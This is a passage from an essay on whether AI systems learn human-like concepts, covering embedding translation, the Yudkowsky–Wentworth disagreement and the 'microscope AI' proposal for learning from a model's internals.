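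This is the closest the debate comes to a guarantee of translation. But it assumes that two learners already make the same predictions about the same observations, so it doesn't help solve the selection problem. It also leaves open how many human concepts meet the conditions. And M might contain R in a form that is very hard to extract, or that the learner never uses, which was the difficulty with finding gravity in the orbit transformer.

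Some text models turn a passage into a long list of numbers, and each model has its own code. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's lists into another's without ever showing it the same passage in both codes. It worked well, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. But all the models had learned from human text, so they may have converged on ways of summarizing the world that come from our language and that other learners would never find.

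### Yudkowsky's alien minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expects an AI's concepts to be very different from ours. In a 2022 essay he wrote that such a system doesn't think in the concepts people use, and that its thoughts probably wouldn't translate well even if we could read them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, compares a model that has learned to predict friendly people to an actor who learns to imitate all the drunks in a pub without getting drunk himself.

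Yudkowsky has also argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist writes up an experiment after seeing the result, but a model predicting the next words of the paper has to anticipate the result. To do this well, the model might need concepts the author never had. So training on human text guarantees that a model can use our words, but may not limit it to our concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-part method of addition is a modest example.

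Wentworth wrote in 2024 that this one disagreement could explain most of the other differences between his view of AI and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his essay. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts related to actions, and much larger ones where the AI's picture of the world includes itself. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because it has nothing like effort.

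Minsky would have disagreed with Yudkowsky about effort, because he expected every intelligence to have to allocate its resources. Basic language models support Yudkowsky, since they do about the same amount of calculation for an easy word as for a hard one and so have little to allocate. But many recent models can reason for longer before answering a harder question. This gives them some use for a concept of difficulty, so the example looks weaker now than it did in 2024.

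Most of the experiments that support convergence deal with orbits, molecules and arithmetic, where Yudkowsky also expects a fair amount of agreement. These experiments are weak evidence about concepts such as harm or consent. Such concepts are also the hardest to test in a language model, because its training data includes so much human writing about them.

### What is at stake for microscope AI

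Chris Olah, who leads research at Anthropic on the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested using AI as a kind of microscope. In a 2019 post about Olah's views, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to make predictions, examine its internals to find out what it had learned, and then use that knowledge themselves instead of letting the model act. Doctors might, for instance, learn from a model of a disease which processes in the body matter most, then decide what to do about them. The approach is attractive for safety because people would understand a plan before anyone carried it out.

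Whether this works depends on what kind of concepts the model has. If they are our own concepts in a different form, researchers can translate them. Chen and colleagues partly did this with the double pendulum's variables, though they needed the correct angles to do it. This case is also the least rewarding, because translation mostly yields concepts we already had.

If the concepts are new, people have to learn them, as four grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. The grandmasters could test an idea within minutes on a chessboard, but a doctor learning a new concept of disease might wait years to find out whether she had understood it.

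Some concepts may be too big for any person to learn. Suppose that whether a drug works depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about the patient, and that the pattern has no shorter description than a complete table. The table has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, and a person reading one entry a second nonstop would need 34 years to finish. A large network could store the whole table, but the table would contain no idea that a teacher could explain. Real diseases are probably less extreme, and doctors might be able to use a rough rule that is usually right.

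According to Hubinger, Olah expected networks to be hard to read while their concepts were still confused, easier as they approached human ability, and harder again as their concepts went beyond ours. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because it plays far better than any human, yet people could still be taught some of its concepts.

Mathematicians are already trying to get knowledge out of AI systems, though mostly from finished proofs and not from a model's internals. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a proof should be intelligible and shareable as well as formally correct. Tao, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), has called for more work on digesting proofs until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", and compressing the Riemann code was a first step in that work.

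People may use what AI finds before this work is finished. 72news.ru also relays comments from a number theorist, Dongryul Kim, who says OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has spared him some technical complications in his own research. Nobody has yet verified the proof, and he isn't sure that anyone understands it. Doctors could likewise try the treatments a model of disease recommended and count how many patients recovered. This might save lives, but they would be following the model's advice without understanding it, which Olah's proposal was meant to make unnecessary.
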